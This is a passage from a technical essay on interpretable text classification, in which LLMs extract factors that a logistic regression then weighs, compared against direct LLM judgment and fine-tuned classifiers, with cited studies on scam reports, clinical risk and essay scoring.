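*Post-selection inference for penalized M-estimators via score thinning* (Perry, Panigrahi and Witten, 2026) uses noise instead of splitting the data. Let $Z$ be a normally distributed summary of the data, and let $W$ be normal random noise, independent of $Z$ and with the same variance. The covariance of $Z+W$ and $Z-W$ is the variance of $Z$ minus the variance of $W$, which is zero. Because $Z$ and $W$ are independent and normal, this means $Z+W$ and $Z-W$ are also independent. The analyst can therefore choose the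 factors using $Z+W$ and calculate the intervals using $Z-W$, much as if they came from separate datasets.

The method covers logistic regression with a lasso penalty and runs on standard software. It uses every report in both steps, which helps when frauds are rare, but the noise widens the intervals. The theory also treats the penalty size as fixed in advance, whereas most people choose it by cross-validation.

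None of these intervals allows for extraction errors, which need their own correction.

### Different models that predict equally well

Even with unlimited data, overlapping factors leave several models that predict almost equally well. Three sets of weights for the deadline and rushing factors give the following predictions, in standard deviations from the average loss:

| Weights (deadline, rushing) | Variation explained | Both factors at +1 | Deadline at +1, rushing at −1 |
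|---|---|---|---|
| 0.79, −0.21 | 36.8% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 0.60, 0 | 36.0% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.50, 0.10 | 35.0% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In predicting a large loss, one model gives rushing a negative coefficient, one gives it zero and one gives it a positive coefficient. Their predictions match on typical reports, where the two factors rise together, but differ on unusual ones. Because unusual reports are rare, test accuracy hardly distinguishes the models. But a person with an unusual case could get a different decision, or a different reason for the same decision, depending on which model the agency happened to pick.

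*A Bayesian spatial model for neuroimaging data*, which deals with overlapping brain measurements, checks whether the coefficients stay the same across splits of the data and reports structure coefficients beside them. The agency could also score each report with several of the good models that FasterRisk collects, and send a person the reports on which the models disagree.

### A weight is not a cause

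The agency can use the weights to calculate how a score would change if a factor changed, but not what would happen in the world. Wilming and colleagues describe a model that uses a patient's sex to correct a blood marker whose normal level differs between men and women. A clinician who sees the weight on sex may wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of the disease.

A coefficient can be a poor guide to a factor's effect even when the factor predicts the outcome. One factor in Feng and colleagues' heart failure models is whether the patient has a scheduled follow-up appointment. Patients with appointments may also have better support at home, in which case booking an appointment for everyone would prevent fewer readmissions than the coefficient suggests. To find out how many it would prevent, the hospital would need an experiment, or data on whatever else distinguishes the patients who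 get appointments.

The same caution applies to telling people what to change. If a lender says that an applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, it is describing its formula, not giving evidence that paying off $1,000 would make the applicant more likely to repay the loan.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known argument for using readable models anyway in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to building an opaque model and then a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the first everywhere, since if it did, nobody would need the first. If it matches 90% of the time, 10% of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

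An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had a weight in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. She argues that people could debate its fairness properly if they could see the formula, without claiming that using only these correlates makes it fair.

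When a formula is visible, readers can also see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Using many inputs also makes data-entry errors more likely. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models must be more accurate than interpretable ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features. On data from Florida, three if-then rules using age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, which used free-text repair tickets among other records, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing problems in the data and fixing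 them. She suggests a rule that nobody should deploy an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would require organisations to report how well an interpretable model performs.

Overlapping factors and suppressors don't undermine Rudin's argument, because it concerns how a model works. A negative weight on rushing correctly describes how the formula uses that factor, even if it describes scams badly. Her claim about accuracy is harder to apply to text, which has no meaningful features until someone extracts them.

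### Has the opaque step only moved?

In the two-stage method, an LLM extracts the factors, so the decision still depends on an opaque model. The weights show exactly how "gift card: yes" became a score, but not how the LLM arrived at "yes". Debole and colleagues make this objection to concept bottleneck models in general. They argue that the whole decision becomes more opaque as the learned concepts drift further from what people mean by their names. Their experiment with celebrity photographs showed that this can happen even when the labels are accurate.

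*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes a test in which researchers covered the part of a picture that contained a concept, and the models still gave values for it. The agency could do the same with text by deleting the sentence about gift cards and running the extractor again. If the answer is still "yes", it came from something else in the report. A short, coherent list of factors can also make a bad system look trustworthy. *AnyBottle* (2026), which builds short concept lists that imitate an opaque image classifier, warns that such a list doesn't prove the classifier is sound.

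The extractor is opaque, but a caseworker can check each factor value against the text, especially if the extractor has to quote the words it relied on. Once the caseworker has independently confirmed a value, it matters little for this report if the LLM reached it for obscure reasons. An opaque extractor is therefore a much smaller problem than an opaque model that decides the case itself.

This reply depends on someone checking. Rudin's arithmetic about typing mistakes also applies to extraction errors. If the extractor gets each value right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, all the values will be right in 86% of reports with three factors, 66% with eight and 31% with 23. A shorter list of factors therefore makes the explanations more reliable as well as easier to read.

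Some values are also hard to check. The caseworker has to read the whole report to confirm a "no", and she can't find anything definite in the text to compare with a graded score or a probability. She can also miss patterns if she checks reports one at a time. For example, errors may be more common when the writer uses dialect, but she would only see this by comparing the values with reference codes across many reports.

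When too many factor values are vague or unchecked, the objection holds, and the linear model is a readable summary of judgments that nobody can examine.

### Do people use such explanations well?

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but the model used either two features or eight, and only some people saw its coefficients.

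People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions. But they didn't follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made them more accurate. The first experiment also included two unusual apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected these prices less than people who couldn't.

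The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out the unusual layout, and the difference between the groups nearly vanished. People who saw the coefficients also did better in an experiment that asked for their own estimate before showing them the model.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested something closer to the agency's task. In one study, 363 people sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent. In another, 342 people told two species of sparrow apart. A logistic regression on six yes/no factors supplied the advice, and a conventional classifier, not an LLM, extracted the factors. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right on 80% of them. The figures below are the shares that people classified correctly:

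| What people saw | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and factors | 83% | 82% |
| Label and factors they could edit | 83% | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from having any advice at all, and the differences between the three kinds of advice were too small to be statistically significant. The factors did help with the emails the model got wrong. People who saw the factors but couldn't edit them classified 68% of those emails correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

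This seems to conflict with the apartment experiments, but the studies showed people different things. Bogani and colleagues showed which factors the model had detected, without any weights, and a reader can check those factors against the email. The apartment experiments showed coefficients, which a reader can't check by looking at the apartment. If this difference explains the results, a caseworker may gain more from seeing the extracted factors and quotations than from seeing the arithmetic, which the agency can keep available for anyone who wants to check it.

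Letting people edit the detected factors had mixed results. People mostly changed values that were wrong. With the sparrows, they edited 33% of the wrongly detected factors and 5% of the correct ones. But about a third of the people who could edit never did. Those who did edit got 86% of the sparrows right, significantly more than people who saw only the label, although they may have been more careful to begin with. Editing did not improve accuracy on the emails.

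Bogani and colleagues think that editing helps when people find the task hard and the factors are easy to see. A striped chest is easy to see in a photograph, but "operational tone", one of the email factors, is harder to spot. A request for gift cards is closer to the striped chest, so editing is more likely to help the agency. But its caseworkers know scam reports far better than the participants knew sparrows, so they may see less reason to consult the factors.

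## Testing against direct LLM judgment

Many comparisons between these classifiers and direct LLM judgment are uneven. Researchers fit a linear model to hundreds of labelled texts, then compare it with an LLM that has seen no labels. If the linear model does better, the reason may be the factors, the labels, or both.

### What a fair test needs

The labelled texts available for the linear model should also be available for direct judgment. Researchers can put some of them in the prompt as worked examples, use them to choose between prompts, or use them for calibration.

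To calibrate direct judgment, the agency asks the LLM for a probability of fraud instead of a yes or no, then uses its old reports to fit a logistic regression that corrects these scores, as it would for a linear model. Lee and colleagues did much the same with their direct question about depression. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can learn any curve that never slopes downwards. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used it to correct the scores of LLM graders that had marked diagnoses more strictly than a panel of experts did.

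Calibration can correct a badly placed threshold or a reversed ranking. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot in which four commercial LLMs judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them labelled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI under any prompt. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked the messages fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so a lower threshold would have caught many more AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings ranked the messages backwards, with an AUROC between 0.20 and 0.34. A logistic regression fitted to labelled messages would give that score a negative coefficient, which turns an AUROC of 0.20 into 0.80. Calibration can't raise the AUROC of a score that already ranks cases in the right direction, so any remaining gap in AUROC has another cause.

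The score also needs enough distinct values. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) asked nine LLMs how confident they were in their answers. The confidence ratings typically gave only about six thresholds, so an agency with time to investigate 10% of its reports might find no threshold that selects 10%. Asking for three decimal places made the ranking worse in all six cases tested.

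With enough labelled reports, the agency can run several versions of each method and learn something different from each comparison:

| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Best direct prompt against a plain one | How much a careless prompt holds direct judgment back |
| Calibrated direct score against the raw score | How much the labels help without any factors |
| Fitted factors against the calibrated direct score | Whether factors help once both methods have the labels |
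| Fitted weights against equal weights | Whether fitting the weights is worth the labels |
| Factors plus the direct score against factors alone | Whether the LLM notices something the list misses |
| Factors plus the direct score against the direct score alone | Whether the factors add anything to the LLM's overall judgment |

In the last two comparisons, the direct score is one more column in the table of factors. It will overlap with the other columns, so test accuracy is a better guide to its value than its coefficient. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) is a good example to follow for this kind of test. It added LLM judgments to ordinary features of exam questions in eight combinations chosen in advance, and reported the results for all eight instead of only the best.

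Adding the LLM's direct score doesn't always help. On the LendingClub loans, AlMarri and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.73 from LightGBM, 0.67 from the best LLM's direct judgment and 0.70 from the two combined. A regression can avoid most of that loss by fitting a weight near zero for the LLM's score.

Both methods should use the same strong, current LLM and a similar number of calls. If the extractor answers ten questions in ten calls, the direct judge could answer ten rewordings of its one question.

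The two methods should also classify the same test texts, because only the texts that exactly one method gets right can reveal a difference in accuracy. If there are 100 such texts among 1,000 test reports, one method has to be right on about 61 of them and the other on 39 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is a difference of 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. With 20 such texts among 100 test reports, the split has to be 15 to 5, a difference of 10 points.

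### How much the labels contribute

Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, measured the effect of an uneven comparison. Three LLMs rated the severity of depression in 706 Reddit posts on a four-step scale, either directly or after reasoning about the symptoms. In the factor version, each LLM marked which of the nine symptoms in a standard questionnaire the post showed, and a rule converted the unweighted symptom count into a severity label. The rule's cutoffs were either taken from the psychiatric manual or fitted to 600 labelled posts.

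The scores below are weighted kappas, which penalise large errors more than small ones. Zero means chance agreement.

| Method | Labels used | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0 | 0.288 | 0.219 | 0.299 |
| Direct answer after reasoning | 0 | 0.340 | 0.504 | 0.462 |
| Symptom count, fixed cutoffs | 0 | 0.322 | 0.423 | 0.395 |
| Symptom count, fitted cutoffs | 600 | 0.489 | 0.526 | 0.499 |

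Counting symptoms did better than reasoning for all three LLMs when the cutoffs were fitted, but worse for all three when they were fixed. For the two larger LLMs, neither difference held up once Chen allowed for chance and variation between runs. When Chen used the same 600 labels to recalibrate the answers given after reasoning, Qwen's score rose to 0.379, still well below 0.489, while the larger LLMs' scores barely changed. So extracting symptoms seems to have helped the small LLM but not the large ones.

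Prompting DeepSeek to reason raised its score from 0.219 to 0.504 without any labels. Recalibrating its plain answers with all 600 labels raised the score only to 0.330.

A single agreement score can also hide the errors that matter most. The symptom counts with fitted cutoffs missed between 43 and 49 of the 56 severe posts. DeepSeek's plain answer had the lowest kappa in the table but missed only 16. An agency should therefore compare methods at thresholds that reflect how harmful each kind of error is, or with every method flagging the same number of cases.

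The labels are doubtful because none of the posts came from a forum about depression, and only three of those labeled severe mentioned self-harm. But on a second set of posts, most of them from mental health forums, counting symptoms again did not significantly help the larger LLMs.

### Ten evolving factors against one direct answer

Butler and colleagues compared the methods on three tasks. The AG News task is to sort news articles into four topics, and the GoEmotions task is to sort online comments into seven emotions. The HELOC task is to predict whether a borrower is at risk of defaulting on a home equity loan, using columns of credit data that the researchers converted to text.

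Claude Haiku 4.5, a small LLM, both wrote the factors and extracted them. The search works as follows:

1. The LLM reads a description of the task, the possible labels and some labelled examples, and writes ten yes/no factors.
2. It answers all ten for each training text in a single call.
3. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty learns to predict the label, and five-fold cross-validation measures its accuracy.
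4. The program collects the misclassified texts, how often each factor is present in each class, and how much accuracy changes when it removes each factor.
5. The LLM receives this information, keeps the factors with the largest weights and replaces others. In the emotion task, for example, a factor for threats replaced one for exclamation marks.
6. The new list becomes the current one only if its cross-validated accuracy is higher. Otherwise it joins a list of rejected attempts, which the LLM sees next time.

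The search ran for 15 rounds, but most of the improvement came early, and the researchers recommend five to ten. Ten rounds take about 5,000 LLM calls. After that, each new text needs one call, as it does with direct judgment.

Each dataset had 500 samples, of which 80% were for training and 20% for testing. The figures are average accuracy over three such splits:

| Task | Word weights | First list of factors | Evolved factors | Direct LLM judgment |
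|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

The test sets had about 100 texts each, so the evolved factors' lead on emotions is only seven more correct answers out of 300. The 95% margin for that difference is roughly eight percentage points either way, even if the three test sets share no texts, so chance could explain the lead. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences on news and credit risk.

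The evolved factors had the best average across the three tasks, at 63.8% against 59.7% for direct judgment, but that lead comes entirely from the credit data. On the two tasks whose data was originally text, direct judgment averaged 64.2% and the evolved factors 61.2%.

The LLM scored 50.7% on credit risk, and its errors were very one-sided. Half of the borrowers in the test set were at risk, but the LLM labelled 77% to 85% of all borrowers that way. It caught 80% to 84% of the at-risk borrowers and recognised only 14% to 26% of the others. Butler and colleagues describe this as a bias towards one class, which is true but understates the problem, because the LLM called about four in five borrowers "at risk" whether or not they were. Its yes/no answers therefore contained almost no information, and recalibrating them could not help. A graded score might have ranked the borrowers better, but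 the study didn't collect one.

The direct prompt used no training data, while the other three methods learned from labels. The comparison did not include a calibrated score, a prompt with examples or a stronger LLM. The credit task also lacks the most natural baseline, a regression on the original columns. The evolved factors include "Number Of Satisfactory Trades < 15" and "Net Fraction Of Revolving Burden > 40", which a line of code could compute without an LLM.

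The result does show that feedback from labels can lead to useful thresholds that the LLM doesn't apply by itself. The final credit model is short enough to read. Two of its ten factors have average weights below 0.1, and a lasso might have removed them. For future work, Butler and colleagues suggest using an L1 penalty to select from a larger pool of factors.

### Overall grades and many smaller ones

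A study of medical education appears to show a much larger advantage for combining scores. In *Validating LLM-Based Essay Scorers*, Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether each of 668 student answers fell in the upper or lower half of human ratings, which used up to 23 specific criteria per task.

Eleven automatic essay scorers, nine of which could run on any of eight LLMs, gave each answer 203 scores for qualities such as content, organisation and grammar. One scorer, MedScore, asked an LLM to grade the answer as a teacher would. A classifier using only the eight LLMs' MedScores reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the two classes) of 68%. A classifier using the other 195 scores reached about 91%.

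The classifier was a linear support vector machine rather than a logistic regression. Both add up weighted inputs, but training a support vector machine sets its weights to keep the two classes as far apart as possible, and the model doesn't produce probabilities without calibration. The model was sparse because an evolutionary search selected which scores to use, not because of a lasso.

The gap between 68% and 91% doesn't measure the advantage of factors over overall judgment. Several of the other 195 scores are also overall grades, produced with different prompts. The search also had far more chances to find a set that did well by luck, since 195 scores allow about 5 × 10^58 possible selections and the eight MedScores allow only 255. It kept 5,000 candidate sets over 100 generations and picked those that did best on ten random test splits, and the published figures are averages on those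 same splits.

With at most ten scores from the full set, the classifier reached 80%. This is a fairer comparison with the eight MedScores, although the search still had many more sets to choose from. With all 35 scores available for a single LLM, the classifier reached between 72% and 76%.

The weights were also hard to interpret. With the same scoring prompt, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 14B both tended to give good answers higher grades, but the classifier gave the two grades weights of opposite sign. Baumartz and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the scores.

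### LLM estimates of patients' risk

Hospitals have good data for testing probability estimates because they learn what happened to each patient. In *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026), Kuo, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 Instant 18 recorded facts about each of 435 intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. They compared its estimates of the risk of death with those of an XGBoost model trained on 1,016 other patients. The trained model had an AUROC of 0.913, and the LLM's ranged from 0.861 to 0.874 across four prompts.

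The LLM's probabilities were much too high. These are the results for its plain prompt, calculated from the published rates:

| Model and threshold | Deaths caught (of 86) | False alarms (of 349 survivors) |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, 0.5 | 50 | 17 |
| XGBoost, 0.16 | 71 | 60 |
| LLM, 0.5 | 83 | 154 |
| LLM, 0.86 | 65 | 84 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the LLM predicted death for more than half of the patients, although only a fifth died. The thresholds that best balanced false positives and false negatives ranged from 0.74 to 0.88. Unlike in the credit task, much of the problem was the threshold, since the scores ranked patients quite well. Calibration on the training patients could have corrected the probabilities, but the study didn't test a calibrated version, and calibration wouldn't have closed the gap in AUROC.

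The prompt with worked examples was also a poor test of whether examples help, because all the examples were patients who had died. With this prompt, the LLM's false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 rose from 154 to about 216.

Direct judgment does better when the LLM is given the doctors' notes. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) predicted death in hospital from notes written in the first 24 hours. Without any training examples, DeepSeek-R1 reached an AUROC of 0.908 and GPT-5 reached 0.898, both higher than the best fine-tuned classifier tested (0.880). But on structured records from another dataset, GPT-5 scored 0.813, well below the best trained model's 0.943.

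Zhu and colleagues also found that adding worked examples to an optimised prompt raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the structured records from 0.762 to 0.860. Every conventional model trained on only ten examples scored lower. A hospital with few past cases might therefore do better with direct LLM judgment than with fitted weights.

Some of the LLMs' highest scores are less relevant to prediction. GPT-5 reached 0.976 for death when it read discharge summaries, but doctors write those after the outcome. Zhu and colleagues treat that task as document classification rather than forecasting.

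An LLM that predicts death well doesn't necessarily predict other outcomes well. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, the best LLM without task-specific training reached 0.942 for mortality but only 0.604 to 0.711 on the other four tasks. None of these hospital studies tested a linear model on factors that an LLM had extracted from the notes, so they show how well direct judgment can work but not which method is better.

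### When direct judgment wins

Sun, Sun and Geng tested a method much closer to the two-stage method. They wrote ten questions for each of three tasks: answering yes/no questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering biomedical questions from research abstracts. The LLM answered each of the ten questions in a separate call, giving a score from 0 to 1, and an L2-penalized logistic regression combined the scores.

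The regression ranked the cases better than the LLM's own confidence in only four of 25 combinations of LLM and task. Three of those four were on the sentence task. The ten questions helped some weaker LLMs but could do real damage to stronger ones. With GPT-4.1-mini on the biomedical task, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.953 to 0.667. (This measure rewards finding the positive cases without including many others, and guessing would score about 0.6 here.)

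The loss in performance came from the questions rather than from combining several answers, since the same LLM scored 0.960 when it answered ten rewordings of the original question. The factor model typically offered 228 possible thresholds instead of six, but an agency can also get finer scores from token probabilities with a tenth of the calls.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared judging a whole answer with checking it piece by piece against a reference text. On one dataset, judging the whole answer was 7 to 16 percentage points more accurate for all four LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the difference came from answers that the reference only partly supported. On another dataset, checking the pieces was at least as accurate for every LLM. The study did not fit a linear model to labels, and such a model might have learned to combine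 the pieces better.

In these tasks, the label describes the text itself, so an LLM that understands the passage needs little further reasoning to label it. Splitting up the question can lose the connections between its parts. The news topics in Butler and colleagues' study are similar.

### Why separate combination can help

Psychologists compared fixed formulas with expert judgment long before LLMs existed. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which both predicted outcomes such as success in graduate school, and the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), found no later study in which expert judgment was better when both used the same coded information. He explained that people are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it."

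His clearest example is a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn. Doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, then rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' coded features did. The two-stage method assumes that LLMs, too, are better at identifying factors in a text than at weighing them.

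A formula has three possible advantages. The first is that its weights are constant, while a person may give grades more weight on Monday than on Tuesday. Suppose the consistent part of a judge's score has a correlation of 0.40 with the outcome, and random variation adds half as much variance again. The correlation of the whole score is then

$$0.40\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{1+0.5}}\approx0.33$$

This explains a finding that Dawes called *bootstrapping* (unrelated to resampling data). Researchers fitted linear models to experts' judgments instead of to the outcomes, and the models usually predicted the outcomes better than the experts did. In one study, this was true for 26 of 29 clinical psychologists. Arnaudo and colleagues describe a similar extension of their method that breaks an LLM's overall verdict down into scores on named factors. A model fitted to judgments needs no outcome data, but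 it copies any mistaken weights along with the sensible ones.

Fitting the weights to real outcomes can correct mistakes in how LLMs weigh factors. *Understanding of Preeclampsia Risk Factors in Large Language Models* changed one fact at a time in 129 invented patients and measured how eight LLMs' risk estimates responded. The LLMs scored between 0.59 and 0.81 on a composite measure of how closely their responses matched a validated medical model. Laubrock found a more extreme case, in which LLMs failed to correctly use information in their own internal activations. Simple linear classifiers fitted to those activations could tell human from AI texts even when the same LLMs' answers ranked the texts backwards.

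Averaging also reduces noise. If eight factors have equal weights and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{8}\approx0.35$. If the halo effect gives the errors a pairwise correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation rises to 0.59, so much of this benefit is lost.

Dawes argued that the exact weights often matter little. At the University of Oregon, a regression on test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college predicted later faculty ratings of graduate students with a correlation of 0.38. Weighting the three factors equally raised the correlation to 0.48. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although that comparison covered only 23 students. Dawes advised having at least 15 to 20 cases per factor before expecting fitted weights to beat equal ones.

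Equal weights also do well in some LLM studies. Chen found that a more flexible model fitted to the nine symptoms did worse than counting them. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found that neither weighting criteria nor arranging them in a hierarchy consistently improved LLM evaluations. But equal weights work only if every factor has the correct sign. On the sentence task, the plain average of Sun, Sun and Geng's ten answers scored 0.46, worse than guessing, while the fitted regression scored 0.91. Correcting the signs by hand recovered only part of the difference.

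### Where the comparison with experts breaks down

In Dawes's comparisons, the formula and the expert used the same coded information. An LLM that judges a scam report directly reads the whole text, so it can also consider an unusual trick that isn't on the list of factors. The trained model did better in Kuo and colleagues' study, but that study is closer to Dawes's comparisons because both models received the same 18 facts.

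LLMs may also be better than people at combining information. Chen had LLMs list the status of each symptom and then choose a severity label. For the two larger LLMs, counting the symptoms on those lists never did significantly better than the label the LLM had chosen. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that when the smallest LLMs compared two things, superficial cues predicted their choices better than the numbers they had given for each thing. Larger LLMs followed their own numbers more closely.

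Constant weights help an LLM more when its answers vary more. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, three LLMs repeated 94% to 97% of their answers after 30 days, which leaves little random variation to remove. They were consistently wrong about some cases, finding only about 30% of those in one legal category. In Chen's experiments, by contrast, the larger LLMs changed 15% to 19% of their labels between identical runs when they reasoned first, and 3% to 4% when a rule counted the symptoms.

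Fitted weights can also fail on texts unlike those they were fitted to. Laubrock fine-tuned an LLM on 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chat messages it ranked human and AI texts backwards. A linear model fitted to one kind of scam report could fail in the same way on another kind.

### Which method suits which task

Direct judgment has the advantage when the label can be read directly from the text, the relevant evidence is too varied to list, or there are too few labelled cases to fit weights. It is also easier to adapt when the categories change, because the agency can edit a prompt without collecting new labels. Direct judgment is more likely to work in all these cases when the LLM is strong.

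Fitted factors have the advantage over direct LLM judgment when the label is a later event that depends on local conditions, the same kinds of evidence recur in most cases, and there are enough past outcomes to learn from. They are especially worth trying if the agency must use a small LLM, for example to keep reports on its own computers.

The consumer agency's task has features of both. Investigators decide later which reports were frauds, and many scams follow familiar patterns, but scammers keep inventing new ones. The agency could start with a calibrated direct score and add factors as confirmed cases accumulate. If the factor model is then as accurate as the direct score on new reports, the agency can choose it for its readable weights. If the direct score is clearly better, the reports on which the two disagree are a good place to look for missing factors.

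## Testing against trained neural classifiers

An agency with thousands of labelled reports could skip the factors and train a neural network on the reports themselves. This worked better than using factors in the hospital experiments of McInerney and colleagues, but their extractor was weak by current standards, and the gap is smaller in newer comparisons.

### What the rivals are

The smallest neural classifier to compare against is a fine-tuned *encoder*, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are the usual choices, and fine-tuning adjusts all of their several hundred million weights. *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) makes it practical to fine-tune a much larger LLM by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. Both kinds of classifier return a label and a probability but no reasons. Software can highlight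 the words that raised the probability, but highlighting "gift card" doesn't show why the phrase had that effect.

Another option is to leave the network as it is and fit a logistic regression to its *embedding*, the list of numbers it computes for a text. The formula is the same as the agency's, but the inputs are thousands of unnamed numbers.

The concept bottleneck LLMs of Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues have named inputs, which a trained layer scores in one pass. The layer is trained to match the scores of a text-similarity model, so a caseworker gets a number for how close the report is to a concept rather than a yes or no that can be checked against a sentence in the report.

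Finally, an LLM can learn a *rulebook*, a short list of written rules for deciding cases.

### How much of the gap a small regression can close

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the classifier in each of 24 language-processing papers from 2024 to 2026 with Jev, a commercial model that the user never trains. Jev receives a text and a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer.

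Given only a question based on the paper's definitions, Jev beat the published score or came within half a point of it on 12 of 46 test sets. Most of those 12 results were against methods that had not been trained on the task's labels. Against methods that had been trained on them, Jev matched the published score on 4 of 38 test sets.

The researchers then added labels. They had 13 test configurations (11 datasets, one of which has three separate scores), each with 500 training labels plus a validation set. They measured each method by how far it moved from the zero-shot score towards the published one:

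$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{zero-shot score}}{\text{published score}-\text{zero-shot score}}$$

One task was to decide whether a piece of advice on Reddit is safe. Jev scored 78.4 zero-shot and the published classifier 96.5. A logistic regression on Jev's answers to better questions scored 93.1, which closes 14.7 of 18.1 points, or 81% of the gap. These are the results for four of the tasks, each on its own paper's measure, with the medians for all 13 configurations:

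| Task | Zero-shot | Calibrated | Optimised questions | Fine-tuned encoder | LoRA | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe advice | 78.4 | 82.6 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.4 | 96.5 |
| Stance of a tweet | 60.7 | 62.0 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Implied meaning | 76.8 | 78.0 | 81.8 | 85.9 | 85.9 | 92.4 |
| Content of student essays | 22.5 | 32.7 | 63.8 | 69.7 | 68.6 | 63.1 |
| Median gap closed | 0% | 23% | 72% | 59% | 97% | 100% |

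The gap between 72% and 59% overstates the difference between the two methods, because the encoder's training was unstable on one dataset, where it ended up far below the zero-shot prompt. Across the other 12 configurations, the two methods were equivalent to within two points. LoRA's lead is better supported. It beat the optimised questions by 3.7 points on average (95% interval 2.6 to 5.1), and was significantly ahead on six configurations and behind on none.

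The model fine-tuned with LoRA, Qwen3.8-27B, was also bigger than the encoders. It is an open LLM with 27 billion weights. When Qwen answered the optimised questions without fine-tuning and a regression combined its answers, the results were significantly worse than the fine-tuned version's on eight configurations and about the same on five. This is probably the cleanest measure here of how much performance an organisation loses by not fine-tuning the LLM, although the search had written the questions for Jev rather than Qwen.

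Šuppa and Kopčan developed their search on eight of the 13 configurations, including the test data, which would normally make the result less trustworthy. But the median was again 72% on the other five, which they chose by a fixed rule once the search was final. The 24 papers are hand-picked and include many hard cases, so the percentages may not hold for text classification in general.

### How the question search works

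The search starts from the original question and some alternatives that an LLM wrote from the task description. It then does the following:

1. Jev answers every candidate question for 400 of the training texts.
2. For each candidate, a logistic regression learns to predict the label from Jev's probabilities, and five-fold cross-validation scores it.
3. An LLM sees the four best candidates, a summary of the results for each class and the eight worst errors, and proposes 20 variants. This step runs four times.
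4. The program tries combinations of good questions and compares the best ones on the validation set.
5. A candidate replaces the original only if it gains at least one point there. The winner then gets a single run on the test set.

Ordinary prompt optimisers score a question by how often the LLM answers it correctly. The new search fits the regression first, then scores the question by how well the regression predicts from the answers. A question can therefore be useful even if Jev answers it wrongly, provided the errors are consistent. On the eight development configurations, a standard optimiser called GEPA closed a median of 35% or 40% of the gap, depending on the version. GEPA closed 66% when it also showed worked examples and calibrated before scoring, and this version did not differ significantly from the new search.

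To check whether the regression alone explained the improvement, the researchers fed the answers to the original question into the same kind of regression. The optimised questions still did better on all eight configurations, by 3.4 to 26.2 points. These scores are from the validation set, which the search had also used to select the optimised questions, so the true advantage is probably somewhat smaller.

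### Are the optimised questions factors?

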